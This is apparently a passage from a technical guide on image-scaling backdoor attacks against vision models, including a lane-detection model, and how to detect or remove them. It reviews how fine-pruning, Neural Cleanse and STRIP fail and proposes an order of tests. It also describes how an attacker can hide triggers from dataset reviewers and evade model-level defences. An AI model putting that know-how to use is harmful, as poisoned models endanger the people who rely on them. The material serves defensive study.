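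The closest test used a fifth method, fine-pruning. It removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images, on the theory that the backdoor depends on them, and then trains the model a little further. Han, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, applied it to models that find lane markings for self-driving vehicles. The trigger was a pair of traffic cones, one standing and one lying on its side. In one version of the attack, the lane annotations were visibly wrong. In the other, each full-size image showed a road with correct annotations, but scaling it down produced an image of a road that turned the other way and had the cones on it.

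Han and colleagues pruned one layer of a model called SCNN and measured how accurately it found the lanes:

| Neurons pruned (of 1,024) | Hidden poison, clean images | Hidden poison, images with cones | Visible poison, clean images | Visible poison, images with cones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9% | 69.6% | 94.4% | 70.5% |
| 200 | 84.9% | 67.2% | 93.6% | 70.3% |
| 300 | 75.3% | 61.3% | 88.2% | 67.1% |
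| 400 | 59.2% | 52.6% | 77.7% | 63.4% |

Pruning lowered accuracy on both clean images and images with cones, whether or not the poison was hidden. A successful defence would have raised accuracy on images with cones to the level for clean images. The result fits the expectation that scaling makes no difference to the model, but it is weak evidence because the two attacks differed in more than the hiding, and the study gives no separate results for the further training after pruning. Since fine-pruning also failed against the visible attack, the test cannot show whether hiding would weaken a defence that works.

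Han and colleagues did not run Neural Cleanse or STRIP, because both need a model that assigns images to classes.

### How reliable the defences are

Researchers introduced the four main methods in 2018 and 2019, mostly with simple triggers in mind. Later tests found many backdoors that escape them:

| Study | Backdoor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Sleeper Agent* (2021) | Trigger absent from all training images | Neural Cleanse never gave the target class an index above 2 |
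| *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) | Larger trigger, or one that works 10–30% less often | Neural Cleanse missed it on handwritten digits |
| *Imperceptible Sample-Specific Backdoor to DNN with Denoising Autoencoder* (2023) | Different trigger for each image | STRIP missed it |
| *Stealthy Low-frequency Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2023) | Subtle change to the whole image | STRIP missed it |
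| *I2I Backdoor* (2024) | Trigger for models that output images | An adapted STRIP failed, because mixing destroyed the trigger |
| *Wicked Oddities* (2024) | Correct labels and carefully chosen training images | STRIP and fine-pruning failed on CIFAR-10 |

In the low-frequency study, fine-pruning began to weaken the backdoor only when accuracy on clean images had dropped to about 40%. Activation clustering did better against *Sleeper Agent*, whose trigger then worked only 15.2% of the time, but the model classified just 72.4% of ordinary validation images correctly.

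Neural Cleanse can also raise false alarms. In the study of sample-specific triggers, it gave an unpoisoned face-recognition model an index above 2. An owner should therefore run the same test on a comparable model from a trusted source before drawing conclusions from the index.

All of these results come from researchers who were presenting a new attack and wanted to show that it evades defences. The results show that the defences can fail, but not how often they fail against an attacker who uses a plain coloured patch. They are also two to five years old. A newer paper, *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026), tested defences on radio signals, with distortion from a transmitter's amplifier as the trigger. Neural Cleanse could not reconstruct the trigger, because the distortion is not a pattern added to the signal, and STRIP did not produce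 the expected drop in entropy. This is weak evidence about images, and it remains uncertain how well current defences work on image models.

Most experiments with scaling used coloured patches, which suit the older defences, but an attacker can use other triggers. Reif and colleagues point out that scaling can hide almost any other backdoor attack, and Reif's earlier report used it to hide a slight warping of the image. An attacker could therefore choose a trigger that evades model-level defences and use scaling to hide it from reviewers of the training files.

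### Repairing the resize step of a backdoored model

A repaired resize step changes what reaches a backdoored model, but the backdoor stays in the model's weights. The effect depends on how the attacker delivers the trigger:

| Trigger in use | After a switch to area scaling |
|---|---|
| Hidden in a submitted file | Only a faint trace reaches the model |
| Drawn openly on a submitted file | Still works |
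| Physical object, such as a sticker | Still works |

The difference comes from how many pixels the trigger covers. At a scaling ratio of 8, averaging leaves at most 6.25% of a hidden square's contrast, because the attacker edited only a few of the 64 pixels in each block. A visible black square fills whole blocks, so those blocks average to black and the square keeps its full contrast. Reif likewise notes that a physical trigger is part of the image before and after scaling.

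Fixing the resizing step after training therefore does little for a system that reads images from a camera. Han and colleagues trained a lane-detection model on images with poison hidden by scaling, then put real cones on the road to trigger the backdoor. The test vehicle mistook a right turn for a left turn and drove into trees at the roadside. Once the model was trained, the attack needed no manipulated image file, so a safer resizing method would not have prevented the crash.

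Reif and colleagues found that the green trigger from their correctly labelled attack was harder to reproduce with a physical sticker than the yellow one. The green trigger's shade and position had not varied during training, so the sticker had to match both closely.

Han and colleagues also report that a median filter failed to remove the hidden cones from an attack image. The resize in that example had a ratio of 4. The lane model with this input size uses OpenCV's bicubic method, which reads every pixel at that ratio. The filter probably failed because it needs unsampled neighbours to rebuild the picture.

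If Neural Cleanse has reconstructed a trigger, the owner can try to remove the backdoor by adding the trigger to clean images, keeping their correct labels and training the model further on them, as *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* describes. How well this works depends on how closely the reconstructed trigger matches the real one. Retraining on a cleaned dataset with a safe resize is more dependable, provided the training does not start from the backdoored weights.

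### An order of tests

Tests on stored files should use the old resize settings, even if the live system already uses a safe method.

1. **Measure accuracy for each class on trusted images.** Reif and colleagues used scaling to swap all the training pictures of two traffic signs. The resulting model misread one sign as the other in 98.4% of cases and made the opposite mistake in 99.6%. Overall accuracy fell from 97.1% to 84.9%. On test images with the same two labels swapped, however, the model scored 95.8%, so test images from the suspect dataset could conceal the problem.
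2. **Try suspected triggers.** If the dataset search has found a manipulated file, the owner can copy its trigger onto trusted images at the model's input size and compare the predictions with those of a clean model. The yellow patch in Reif's test, for example, would have exposed the backdoor, because only the poisoned model linked it to the 100 km/h class.
3. **Run Neural Cleanse** on the model and on a trusted model for the same task.
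4. **Run activation clustering and spectral signatures** on the training images, using the original resize. A reviewer should look at the flagged images at both sizes.
5. **Run STRIP** on stored or incoming files, using the resize step that the model used or will use for them.

Some results justify firmer conclusions than others:

| Test | If it finds something | If it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
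| Accuracy for each class | The model has a fault, perhaps from poisoning or poor labels | The model may still have a backdoor |
| Suspected trigger | A large difference from the clean model confirms a backdoor | That trigger does not work in the form tested |
| Neural Cleanse | One class is suspicious; try the reconstructed trigger on new images | A small trigger that works on all images is less likely |
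| Activation clustering, spectral signatures | The flagged files need review; they may be rare but genuine examples | The poison may be too common in its class or too similar to clean images |
| STRIP | The file may contain a trigger | The file may contain a trigger that does not survive mixing |

Only the second test can confirm a backdoor by itself, and none of the five can rule one out. If the dataset contained confirmed attack images, the owner should retrain the model without them even if all five tests find nothing.
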